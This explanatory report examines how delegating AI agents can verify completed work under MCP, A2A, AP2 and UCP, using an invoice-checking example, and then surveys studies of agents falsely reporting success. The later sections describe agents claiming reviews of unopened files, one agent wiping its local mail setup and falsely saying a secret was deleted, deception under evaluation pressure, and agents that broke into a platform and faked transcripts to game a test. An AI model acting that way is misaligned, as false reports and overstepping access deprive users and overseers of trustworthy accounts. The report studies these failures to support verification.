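# Verifying completed work when AI agents delegate to one another

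## How AI agents hand work to one another

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as querying a database, running code, sending a message or placing an order. It largely chooses these steps itself. Agents now also pass parts of their work to other agents, some of which belong to other companies. They do so through shared protocols, which are common formats for the requests and replies that programs exchange. When the receiving agent stops work, it sends back a message that the task is complete, but the common protocols give the first agent no standard way to check that the work was done. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing over tasks, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) wrote that under the leading agent-to-agent protocol, an agent would accept a task marked as completed without additional verification.

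### Tools and other agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools such as databases, search engines and calendars. The tool's provider runs an MCP server. The agent's side, the client, can request a list of the server's tools. It then sends a request that names one tool and supplies the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. In an example from the release notes that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published on 28 July, the client calls a tool named "search" with the single input "otters". Since that release, every request has carried its own protocol version and the client's identity, so any copy of the server can answer it without a record of earlier requests. An optional protocol extension called Tasks handles work that outlasts a single exchange, but it works only where both sides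 support it.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol connects agents to each other. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps of an exchange. An agent that offers its services, the remote agent, publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. The agent that wants something done, the client, reads the card and sends a message describing the job. The remote agent may answer at once, or it may open a task with its own identifier. The client can then follow the task until it reaches a final state such as "completed". The remote agent returns any output, such as a file, a table or text, as an artifact.

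The two protocols differ in how much the client can expect to know about the answer. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes tools as predictable, with structured inputs and outputs. A database query, for example, returns rows or an error. Agents plan, use several tools and may hold a long exchange before they finish, so an agent's reply is often partly a description of its own conduct, which the client must trust or find a way to check. Many jobs need both protocols. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives the example of a financial planner that a user tells to draw up a budget and invest $1,000. A host agent uses A2A to ask a data agent to gather market data. A transaction agent later uses MCP to call a bank's software and make the investment.

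A2A's designers built it for agents that cannot see one another's inner workings. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the client gets a card, a task identifier and the states that the task passes through, but not the remote agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. A supplier may need this secrecy because its working steps are trade secrets, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, or because privacy law forbids it to reveal the data it worked on. But the secrecy also prevents the client from watching the work it has asked for.

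Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025), which presented it as a complement to MCP. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation that June, and version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, when that body formed in December 2025, and A2A joined it there on 17 August 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and describes production use in supply chains and financial services. It also describes delegation between companies on ordinary phones, where Huawei's assistant Celia can hand long-running tasks to agents inside other developers' apps. MCP is larger, with close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software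 kits.

### Delegation chains and scope

The agent that hands over a task is the delegator, and the agent that accepts it is the delegatee. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the whole task is done. Delegation divides a job into pieces and also assigns authority to act and responsibility for the outcome, which is why Tomašev and colleagues treat it separately from planning.

A delegatee may pass part of its task to another agent, forming a delegation chain in which each handover is one hop. In a chain from A to B to C, A may have terms with B, and B with C, without any direct connection between A and C. B may even prefer that A never learn about C. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) points out that, as a result, no party in current designs of this kind sees enough of the system to detect an attack spread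 over several agents.

Each agent in a chain has a scope, which defines what it may do, with which resources, for which purpose and until when. Scope attenuation is the rule that a delegator may narrow this authority at each hop but never widen it. For instance, an agent that can read and edit a company's file store might give its delegatee permission to read a single folder until the evening. As of early 2026, neither protocol enforced such limits by itself. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, states that when agent A delegates to agent B, no mechanism verifies A's authority, constrains B's scope or records the delegation.

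Instructions can also lose content as agents pass them on, and permissions do not restore it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this usually happens. A coordinating agent summarises the user's task and gives a second agent only a partial description. The second agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. The call passes its identity check but is no longer connected to what the user authorised. Similarly, "check every invoice" can become "look for mismatches in these invoices" by the end of a chain, and the agent that receives it might read this as permission to check only a sample.

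### Two hundred invoices

Suppose a company wants to know whether its suppliers delivered what they billed for. Its agent, A, must find the delivery record for each of 200 invoices, compare the goods and quantities, and flag any mismatch. A gives the job to agent B. B keeps 120 of the invoices and passes 80 to agent C, which another company runs. C checks 30 of them, skips the other 50, and reports "completed, no mismatches".

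| | C checks all 80 and finds nothing wrong | C checks 30 and skips 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices compared with delivery records | 80 | 30 |
| Task state that B receives | completed | completed |
| Text that B receives | "completed, no mismatches" | "completed, no mismatches" |

Only the first row differs, and B cannot see it. C's report would also be the same whether the 50 skipped invoices contained no mismatches or a dozen. If they contained none, half of C's sentence would be true by luck. Asking C for a longer report does not solve the problem, because C could return an 80-line table with "match" on every line.

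B also cannot tell from the reply why C stopped. C may have run into a time limit, misread a failed query as an empty result, or cut the work short to save money. Tomašev and colleagues observe that such opacity hides the difference between incompetence and malice.

A similar problem occurs in practice with a single agent. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that scans code for errors, and filtered the output down to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean." The line showed that the linter had finished, but not that the code had no errors. According to the study, the problem is that such a report claims a broader outcome than the agent's real action established. C's report likewise makes a broad claim based on a real action. C did check invoices,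 and it found no mismatches among those it checked.

C's sentence is a completion claim, a delegatee's statement that a task is done. Completion evidence is anything besides the claim itself that lets someone else, the verifier, check whether the delegatee did the task as asked. The verifier can be a person, an organisation or a program. The best evidence in the invoice case would probably come from outside C. If a third company runs the database of delivery records, the database's log would show look-ups for 30 invoices and none for the other 50. (A log with 80 look-ups would be weaker evidence than it seems, since C could fetch a record without comparing it with the invoice.) C's own activity log is much weaker evidence. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies here on Zhao and colleagues' result that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing from it.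 Even if nobody has tampered with C's log, C could have left the 50 invoices out of it.

A provenance record shows who delegated what to whom and which agent produced each output. For example, it might show that A gave B 200 invoices, B gave C 80 of them, and C produced this file. If somebody later discovers an unpaid delivery or a false bill, the company can use the record to trace it back to C, but the record does not help anyone discover the problem sooner. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) reports this gap in its own protocol for routing work among AI models, where provenance recorded who produced a result but not how anyone had verified it. The paper's remedy was to add a field for the kind of check the result had gone through, with values from "unverified" to "human verified".

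### Hashes and signatures

Most proposals for better records use two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different hash. For a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If B keeps the hash of C's report, it can later check whether a given file is the same report.

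A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The deployer, the organisation that runs an agent, keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if somebody has altered the message or signed it with a different key.

With these tools a named party can issue an attestation, a signed statement that something happened or that the party checked it. The signature makes the statement hard to forge or disown, but doesn't show that it is true. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages that carry proofs of their claims, notes that plain signing doesn't stop an agent that holds the key from labelling its own results however it wants. If C's deployer falsely reports "completed, no mismatches" and signs the report, the signature B receives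 will still be valid.

### Four questions about a finished task

Discussions of trust between agents often confuse four questions: who acted, whether that agent had authority to act, which output it returned, and whether it did the work as asked. An answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another, so it helps to ask each question separately about the invoice case.

Signatures are strong evidence of who acted. If the reply carries a valid signature from C's deployer, B knows that it came from that company's key and not from an impostor. Version 1.0 of A2A added signed agent cards, which let a client verify the identity behind a card before sending any work.

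An agent's authority needs to be verified separately from its identity. C may be who it appears to be and still lack permission to open the delivery records. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) also stresses that valid evidence of authorisation does not authenticate the request carrying it. An attacker who copied the permission that B issued to C could use it in a request that C never made.

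Knowing which output an agent returned matters most in a dispute. Suppose C's company later claims that its agent reported "30 of 80 checked" and that B altered the text. A signed hash of the original reply would settle the argument. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) aims to provide this kind of evidence for use after something goes wrong, by tying the exact bytes an agent released to the parties who signed for them.

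None of this would reveal the 50 skipped invoices. *Beyond the Document* (2026) notes that a verifier can establish that a signed list of files identifies certain bytes without establishing that the numbers in them are true. In the invoice case, the first three answers can all be satisfactory, since C acted, it had permission to read the records, and the file B has is the one C sent, but the fourth answer is still no. A good answer to the fourth question doesn't settle the other three either, because C might have matched all 80 invoices correctly with a database password it had no right to use.

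The difficulty of the fourth question depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues rank tasks by verifiability, the difficulty and cost of validating the outcome. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code are at the easy end, and open-ended research is at the hard end. Matching invoices is towards the easy end, because each invoice has a definite answer that anyone with access to the delivery records can look up. B could be certain by checking all 80 invoices again, but it would then be repeating the work it gave to C.

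## What MCP, A2A and the payment protocols record when a task ends

Besides a state and a sentence, C's reply to B has identifiers, times, attached outputs and room for extra data, any of which could in principle carry evidence that the task was completed. The protocol specifications define what each field means and which side fills it in. Two more protocols apply when agents pay for things. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers permission to spend, and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers shopping. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists both among the protocols that grew out of A2A's system of extensions.

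### MCP counts a tool error as completed

An ordinary MCP tool call keeps the client waiting until the server answers. With the Tasks extension, the server can immediately return a task identifier, which the client uses to check the task's status and later retrieve the result. Tasks began as an experimental part of MCP in November 2025 and became a separate extension with the release of 28 July 2026 (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*).

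The server controls nearly all of this record. The client only signals that it can handle tasks, and the server decides whether to create one, issues the identifier and sets the status. In the June 2026 draft of MCP's *Tasks* specification, the status is "working", "input_required", "completed", "failed" or "cancelled". The task also includes the times it was created and last updated, a limit on how long the server will keep it, and an optional free-text status message. A completed task includes a result and a failed one includes an error. The task has no field for a signature, a hash or a log of what the tool did.

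MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a common format in which one program asks another to run a procedure and receives either a result or an error. The draft reserves "failed" for JSON-RPC errors, such as an internal fault in the server. If the tool returned any result, the task counts as completed, even if the result carries the flag "isError: true", which means that the tool itself ran into an error. The draft forbids servers to use "failed" in that case, to keep protocol faults separate from all others.

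Suppose C looks up delivery records through an MCP server, and the server's tool cannot open the database. This invented response, without its outer JSON-RPC wrapper, would follow the rules:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "taskId": "b7c1f0e2-4a6d-4f0b-9a57-3d1c8e52a904",
  "status": "completed",
  "createdAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:04Z",
  "ttlMs": 3600000,
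  "result": {
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Could not open delivery records: access denied" }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The word "complete" in the first line refers only to the reply. A client that checks on a task still in progress also gets "complete", as Vaswani's sample responses show. (Some examples in the draft had "task" here, contrary to the draft's own rule.) The status "completed" means that the tool call ended in a result. Only the error flag and the text show that the tool looked up nothing, so a client program that reads only the status would log a success.

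The July release kept this rule. Vaswani describes it in the same terms, and on 29 July the documentation for MCP's C# software kit listed results with the error flag under "completed" and only JSON-RPC errors under "failed". The wording has changed slightly since the draft, which described a completed request as having "completed successfully". The November 2026 overview of the extension, MCP's *Tasks*, has only "The operation finished", which fits the rule better.

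The rule is sensible because the client receives what the tool call would have returned if the client had waited, so software that already handles flagged errors can go on doing so. A developer who knows to look for the flag can also find it easily. The larger limitation is that the tool's side sets the flag. If C's look-up tool mistakes a timeout for an empty list, it will return a response marked "isError: false" that looks the same as a correct one.

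A "failed" status also doesn't prove that the task had no effect. A tool may have sent an order or changed a file before the JSON-RPC error occurred, and the draft allows a server to mark a task as failed once its time limit has passed. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel, but it doesn't have to stop work. After the time limit, the server may delete the task, and the July release removed the method for listing tasks. A client that might need the record in a later dispute therefore has to save its own copy.

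### In A2A, the agent declares its own task completed

A2A keeps a fuller record. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference for version 1.0, lists the fields of each task as an identifier, a status, a set of artifacts, a history and custom metadata. The status contains a state, a time and an optional message.

An A2A task starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". It can pause as "input required" or "auth required" while the agent waits for information, a credential or an approval. It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". "Rejected" means the agent decided not to do the task. A ninth value, "unspecified", covers an unknown state. Google Cloud's reference defines "completed" as finished successfully and "failed" as finished with an error. An A2A agent that could not open the delivery records should therefore report "failed", whereas an MCP server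 would report "completed" with a flag.

The remote agent makes that judgement about its own work. Ghumare reproduces a sample whose code runs the agent, puts its output in an artifact, and sends the state "completed" with the text "Done!". The code does not check the output before sending that state. A developer could add a test and send "failed" if the output did not pass, but a client that receives "completed" cannot tell from the state whether the developer added one.

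The client has no corresponding step for accepting or refusing a finished result. Google Cloud's reference lists eleven operations, and none of them records such a decision. They let a client send messages, read, list and cancel tasks, follow their progress, manage notifications and fetch a more detailed agent card. Once a task has reached a final state, sending it another message or trying to cancel it produces an error. A2A's *Life of a Task*, which predates version 1.0, justifies this rule by saying that a finished task that never changes gives other programs a reliable record of its inputs and outputs. A client with a follow-up request opens a new task, which can refer back to the old one. If B found the 50 skipped invoices and complained to C, C's original task would still have the state "completed".

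An artifact may hold a web address instead of the output itself. This is a weak record because the content at that address can change after the task ends, and the artifact has no standard field for a hash that would reveal the change.

The history contains the messages of the task, such as B's request and perhaps a question from C about date formats, but not actions such as C's database look-ups. It may also be incomplete, since a client can ask for a certain number of recent messages and the server may return fewer. For a simple request, the agent may reply with a single message instead of creating a task, which leaves no state, artifacts or history.

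In a delegation chain, each delegation has its own task. If agent A gives a task to agent B, and B gives part of the work to agent C, A's task with B has no dedicated field for B's task with C. A can read what B returned, but cannot tell from the standard fields that C did part of the work or what state C's task ended in.

### Only the agent card has a signature field

A2A version 1.0 provides a signature field only for agent cards. Google Cloud's reference shows none for tasks, statuses, messages or artifacts. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 introduced the field, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check a signature.

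To sign a card, the deployer's software rewrites it in a standard form, with entries in a fixed order and fixed spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signs those bytes. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks it with the public key that the signature points to. This defends against an attacker who copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the web address, so that clients send their jobs to the attacker. The attacker could still sign the altered card with their own key. Ghumare therefore has the client verify the signature first, and then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind that key.

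A valid card shows that the holder of a particular key published the agent's description, including its address and skills, but does not cover the agent's later replies. While B and C exchange messages, the encrypted connection lets B confirm that it has reached the server at C's address, but it gives B no evidence that A, an auditor or a court could check afterwards. If B changed three lines of C's table before passing it on, A could not detect the change from A2A's standard fields.

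Two companies can still agree to add signatures. Artifacts and messages have fields for metadata and for a list of the extensions they use, and these could hold a signature or a proof. An agent's card can mark an extension as required, so that any client must support it. A client that wants evidence has less power, because it must first find an agent whose card offers a suitable extension.

### How the DeepMind diagnosis holds up

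Tomašev and colleagues published their assessment of these protocols in February 2026, a month before A2A 1.0 became final. Their main criticism, that A2A clients accept completed tasks unchecked, is fair as a description of default behaviour. Version 1.0 does not oblige a client to accept anything, and B's software can test C's table before using it, but the protocol supplies no such test. The sample client in Ghumare's guide shows the likely default. It waits for any of the four final states, clears the task's identifier and is ready for the next message.

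They also found no standard place in A2A for zero-knowledge proofs, hardware attestations or signature chains. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a program ran correctly without revealing the data it used. A hardware attestation is a signed report from a protected part of a processor about which program is running there. A signature chain would carry a signature from each agent that handled the work. This is still true of version 1.0, because the signature on an Agent Card is not tied to any task. Extensions could carry such evidence, but each one works only between parties that have adopted it.

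They also wrote that A2A had no structured way for two agents to settle scope, cost and liability in advance, and suggested adding a set of fields in which the agents would agree on the evidence before work starts. Version 1.0 has neither. The settings sent with a request cover the output formats the client accepts, notifications, the length of the history and whether the client will wait for the result. Anything else, such as "check all 80 invoices, not a sample", has to go into the message or into custom metadata.

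They credited A2A with some features that version 1.0 does not define. They described the agent card as listing an agent's prices and verifiers, but the card has no standard field for either. They also mentioned updates such as "task blocked" and "resource warning", which are not among the nine states, so an agent can only put them in the text of a status message.

Critics faulted MCP for exposing results without the reasoning or steps behind them. The Tasks extension has since added statuses and times, but it still doesn't record the steps. The June draft ruled out MCP's usual progress and log notifications for tasks, which left the free-text status message as the main way to report progress.

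### What an AP2 mandate proves

Google developed AP2 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords. Version 0.2 came out at the same time. An Alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now developing specifications for purchases by agents, with AP2 as one of its starting points.

AP2 is based on mandates, which are signed authorisations for an agent to buy something. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two. Suppose C's company charges $40 to check 80 invoices, and B buys the service on behalf of its own company. C's company, the merchant, signs a checkout that lists the service and the price. B then presents a checkout mandate, which contains a hash of that checkout and proves to the merchant that B may buy exactly what it lists. A separate payment mandate contains the same hash and proves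 to the payment credentials provider and the payment processor that B may pay for that checkout. The merchant and the processor each return a receipt that records whether it accepted the mandate it received.

A person can authorise a purchase in two ways. They can review the final checkout and approve it on a trusted screen, which an AI model may not operate, or they can sign a set of limits in advance and let the agent sign the final mandates with its own key. Version 0.2 added support for the second method. The merchant and the payment firms receive the person's limits with the agent's mandates and check that the purchase stays within the limits.

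AP2 gives strong evidence of what was authorized. The specification treats the AI agent as a potential attacker and requires conventional, predictable code for every check. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what each party saw and approved.

However, all of these documents concern the purchase. The checkout receipt shows that the merchant accepted the mandate, but doesn't show whether the merchant later delivered. If C checked 30 invoices and skipped 50, both mandates and both receipts would still be valid and accurate. They would help B's company claim a refund by proving that it had ordered and paid for 80 checks, but the company would first have to find out about the missing 50 in some other way.

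Tomašev and colleagues made the same criticism in February. They added that AP2 had no staged payments, no way to reverse a payment and no escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work passes a check. The version 0.2 specification defines none of these. It also leaves dispute resolution procedures and the transfer of a mandate from one shopping agent to another out of scope, so it does not yet cover purchases through a delegation chain. Ghumare notes that payment authorisation runs separately from A2A. A buyer who wants to withhold payment until an A2A task passes a check has to build the connection between them.

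### UCP records what the seller reports

UCP standardises how a shopping platform and a business exchange information about what the business offers, what is in the checkout and what happens to the order. Shopify storefronts now advertise support for the version dated 25 August 2026, in which the *AP2 Mandates Extension* connects UCP to AP2 0.2. If both sides support the extension, the business must sign every checkout it returns, and the platform must supply mandates before the purchase can go through. Neither side may switch back to an unprotected checkout partway through.

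A UCP checkout also ends as "completed" or "canceled", but "completed" here refers to the purchase. UCP's *Order Capability* describes an order as the outcome of a successful checkout, so the seller may not have started work when the checkout is complete. In MCP, "completed" means that a tool call has returned a result; in A2A, that an agent considers its task finished; and in UCP, that a customer has placed an order. Software that translates between the protocols could easily substitute one meaning for another.

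Of the four protocols, UCP comes closest to recording performance. An order shows how many units the customer bought and how many the seller has fulfilled, so an order for invoice checks could show 80 bought and 80 fulfilled. It also has a log of delivery events, to which the business adds entries without altering old ones, and a second log for refunds, returns and disputes. In a sample order from UCP, the delivery log contains a "delivered" event with its time and the item concerned.

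The business supplies these entries, so a "delivered" event is still only its own claim that the task is complete. For physical goods, that claim is fairly easy to check, because the carrier has its own tracking records and the customer knows whether the parcel came. A customer who receives a table with 80 rows marked "match" has no similarly easy way to check whether the work was done correctly.

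Signatures on the updates do not change this. Google's *Order lifecycle implementation* (2026), written for an earlier version of UCP, tells businesses to sign the order updates they send to Google and offers two methods. In the first, the business signs with a secret key that Google has shared with it. Google can be confident about who sent the update, but an outsider cannot, because Google could have produced the same signature. The second method is an ordinary digital signature, which outsiders can also check.

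Tomašev and colleagues expected UCP to need significant extension before it could handle abstract computing tasks, because its designers built it around products, checkouts and deliveries. UCP has since expanded towards hotel bookings instead. Its *Announcements* (2026) reports a draft, published on 25 September, that covers price and availability checks, guest registration and payment schedules.

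### The four protocols compared

The table applies the four questions about a finished task to each protocol's standard fields and excludes anything two companies might add by private agreement.

| | Who acted? | Did it have authority? | Which output did it return? | Did it do the work as asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP with Tasks** (28 July 2026) | The server gives its own name and version, unsigned | No field in the task record | A result under the task's identifier, unsigned, which the server may later delete | Only the server's status and the tool's error flag |
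| **A2A 1.0** | A signed card can identify the key behind an agent's description, but the task is unsigned | The card lists login requirements, and an agent can pause to ask for authorisation | Artifacts with identifiers, unsigned | Only the agent's own "completed" or "failed" |
| **AP2 0.2** | Signatures identify those who authorised and accepted the purchase | Yes, for one purchase and its payment | No output, only a signed list of what the customer bought | Not recorded |
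| **UCP** (25 August 2026) | With the AP2 extension, the business signs the checkout | With the AP2 extension, mandates prove permission to buy | An order with items and quantities | Only the seller's own delivery events |

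## How often agents report work they have not done

Measured rates of false completion claims range from under 1% to about 90%, partly because some researchers report false claims as a share of all runs and others as a share of failed runs. An A2A client that receives the state "completed" can't see whether the other agent failed, so deciding how far to trust the message requires a different figure, the share of "completed" messages that are false. That share depends on how often agents fail and how often they report a failure as a success.

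### Reports compared with the state of the system

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which agents change flights, process refunds and fix phone accounts. After each run, a program compares the final state of the system with the state the task called for. The agents used models from eight families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and failed 1,730 times. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent claimed success in its last message, for example by reporting a refund that was not in the database. In 753 the agent admitted that it could not finish, and in the other 361 the last message was ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by searching for typical phrases, and the results matched human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

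False claims made up just under half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani suggests that agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but offers this only as a hypothesis because just one domain allowed such checks and it contained only 15 false claims.

A smaller experiment comes closer to delegation over MCP. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) gave agents running on seven models an MCP interface to a live data service spread over several sites. Tasks included copying a file to a named site and confirming that it had arrived, and deleting a file from every site. A separate program, hidden from the agents, checked the service until a 30-second deadline. When no faults were added, 23 of 56 copying runs missed the deadline,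 and the agents reported 21 of those as done. They also reported 12 of 16 failed deletions as done.

In the copying runs, 21 of the agents' 45 completion claims (47%) were false. That count is somewhat harsh, because in five of the 21 cases the file did arrive, but after a deadline that the original prompt had not mentioned. When Orzechowski and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that gave the exact target and the deadline and told the agent to keep checking, failures fell from 23 to 8 of 56, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

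### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

The nearest match to the 200 invoices is OverclaimBench, a test made up of five file-review tasks, from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026). One task is a security audit of a billing service, and another is a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Every task was feasible, and the files always fit within the amount of text the model could take in at once. The standard for reading was lenient, since a file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

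Across 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). Of those 774 runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409, didn't mention the unread files in 213, and admitted to them in 152. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

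Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their rates therefore shouldn't be applied to agent work in general, but they are probably a fair warning about long, repetitive checks like the one A asked B to do.

The table puts these results on the same three scales. For the first and last rows, the last column assumes that every successful agent also claimed success. If some did not, the true share is higher.

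| | False claims among failed runs | Among all runs | Among completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, customer service | 36% | 6% | at least 7% |
| Orzechowski and colleagues, copying a file | 91% | 38% | 47% |
| Orzechowski and colleagues, deleting a file | 75% | 21% | not reported |
| Smyth and colleagues, explicit claims of a full review | 53% | 36% | at least 53% |

### False reports in real use

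Most evidence from deployment concerns coding agents, whose users often keep full records of a session. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* finds that 162 (37%) of 435 reports sampled from real sessions contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. A typical report had about six checkable claims, so one bad claim does not mean the whole task failed. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version and the new one had not started.

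Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.6% of those episodes the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too soon. This is a share of objections, not of all agent reports, and it leaves out false reports that no developer noticed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) has the same limit because it draws on users' accounts of failures. It counts 679 in which an agent misreported its actions. One user later found that one of 15 files had not changed, although the agent had reported that it had.

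*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a false report that only an outside check exposed. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing a group of agents in a live laboratory, where each agent had its own email account and computer. One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its local email setup and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. The study looked for vulnerabilities and did not estimate how often they occur.

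Developers also measure false reports, and their figures can be far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated search of training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. The search flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes on training tasks that several models shared. It flagged 0.20% of episodes across all training tasks for the earlier Claude Fable 5, but Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's search flags only clear-cut cases and covers a far wider mix of tasks than five long file reviews. A buyer who read only one of these figures would badly misjudge the risk in the invoice job.

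### Four causes of a false report

C's "completed, no mismatches" could be false for several reasons. C may have made an honest error or stopped early. It may have learned in training to write reports that satisfy a grader or user, whether or not they are accurate. Or an attacker may have taken control of C and made it falsify the report. These causes can combine, as when an agent stops at 30 invoices and then writes the report it expects will satisfy the user. The remedy also depends on the cause, since asking C to check again may correct an honest error but achieves nothing if an attacker controls C.

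The clearest case of honest error comes from a stress test in *Incident-Arena* (2026). Agents had to repair a database while a process outside their reach broke it again about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that the fault was resolved. Each of those agents had tested the repair by writing to the database, and the write had succeeded just before the fault returned. On the ordinary version of the task, all 17 agents repaired the database and reported it correctly.

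Orzechowski and colleagues trace five of the 21 false reports in the copying experiment to agents that took the acceptance of a transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and four to agents that mistook the size of a whole folder for the size of the file. One agent did not check at all. Another six agents had read that nothing was at the target and reported the task done anyway. Those six reports are harder to call honest errors, although the records cannot show why the agents made them.

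OverclaimBench identifies stopping early more directly, because it measures what the agent read separately from what it claimed. It doesn't explain why the agent made the claim, and its definition of overclaiming leaves out intent. Advani found a related pattern in runs by older models such as GPT-4o on AppWorld, a test of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. On the easiest tasks, agents that failed but claimed success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, while those that admitted failure had made 37. On the hardest tasks, the agents that claimed success had made more calls, 51 compared with 34, so stopping early cannot explain all of these false claims.

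A study has to vary the pressure on an agent while keeping the task the same to show that the agent shapes its report for an audience. *DecepEval* (2026) does this and finds more deception under pressure than in neutral runs. In one pair of runs, the agent in the neutral version truthfully reported that it had not delivered the software. Under pressure from an evaluation, it recognised the same defect but overstated how complete the work was. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) instead compares agents' answers with logs. In one example, the agent gave a specific dose after the log read "Dose found: None", which makes simple misreading an unlikely explanation.

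Training is a plausible cause of this behaviour. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the OpenAI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026 while trying to game a security test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, though no attacker had compromised the agents.

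None of these studies measures how often compromised agents falsify reports in deployment. Orzechowski and colleagues explicitly leave adversarial behaviour out of their test. Experiments with planted malicious agents can measure how often an attack works, but not how often anyone attempts it.

Field data often don't show why an agent misreported its work. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 48% of the misreporting episodes they studied. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* classifies what was wrong with each claim, such as a missed requirement or a test of the wrong version, but not why the agent made it. Anthropic's search also detects the contradiction without explaining it.

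### Longer tasks and newer models

No study here varies the length of a task while holding everything else fixed. OverclaimBench suggests that larger tasks give agents more chance to leave something undone, since small collections of files did not reliably cause the problem. Among agents that left a review incomplete, those that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

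In AppWorld, the share of failures that agents reported as successes fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. Harder tasks are not necessarily safer to delegate, because agents normally fail more often on them and false claims could still rise as a share of all runs.

Newer models do better on some measures. On training tasks common to Anthropic's models, the rate of false self-reports fell from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. But Smyth and colleagues found no sign that the more capable Claude and GPT models were more candid about an incomplete review. They say OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Both findings can be true, because a model that finishes more of its tasks has fewer failures to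 misreport.

The trend in real use is unclear. Tang and colleagues found that misreporting made up a growing share of developers' complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints of all kinds became rarer per message. The growth was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools, so it may partly reflect a shift from one to the other.

### What single-agent results imply for chains

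Nearly all of these rates describe one agent reporting to a person or a test program. None of the studies breaks down false claims by the number of handoffs between agents, or tracks a false claim through agents run by different companies. Anthropic lists multi-agent work among the possible blind spots of its behavioural tests, in which a single investigating model plays the other agents.

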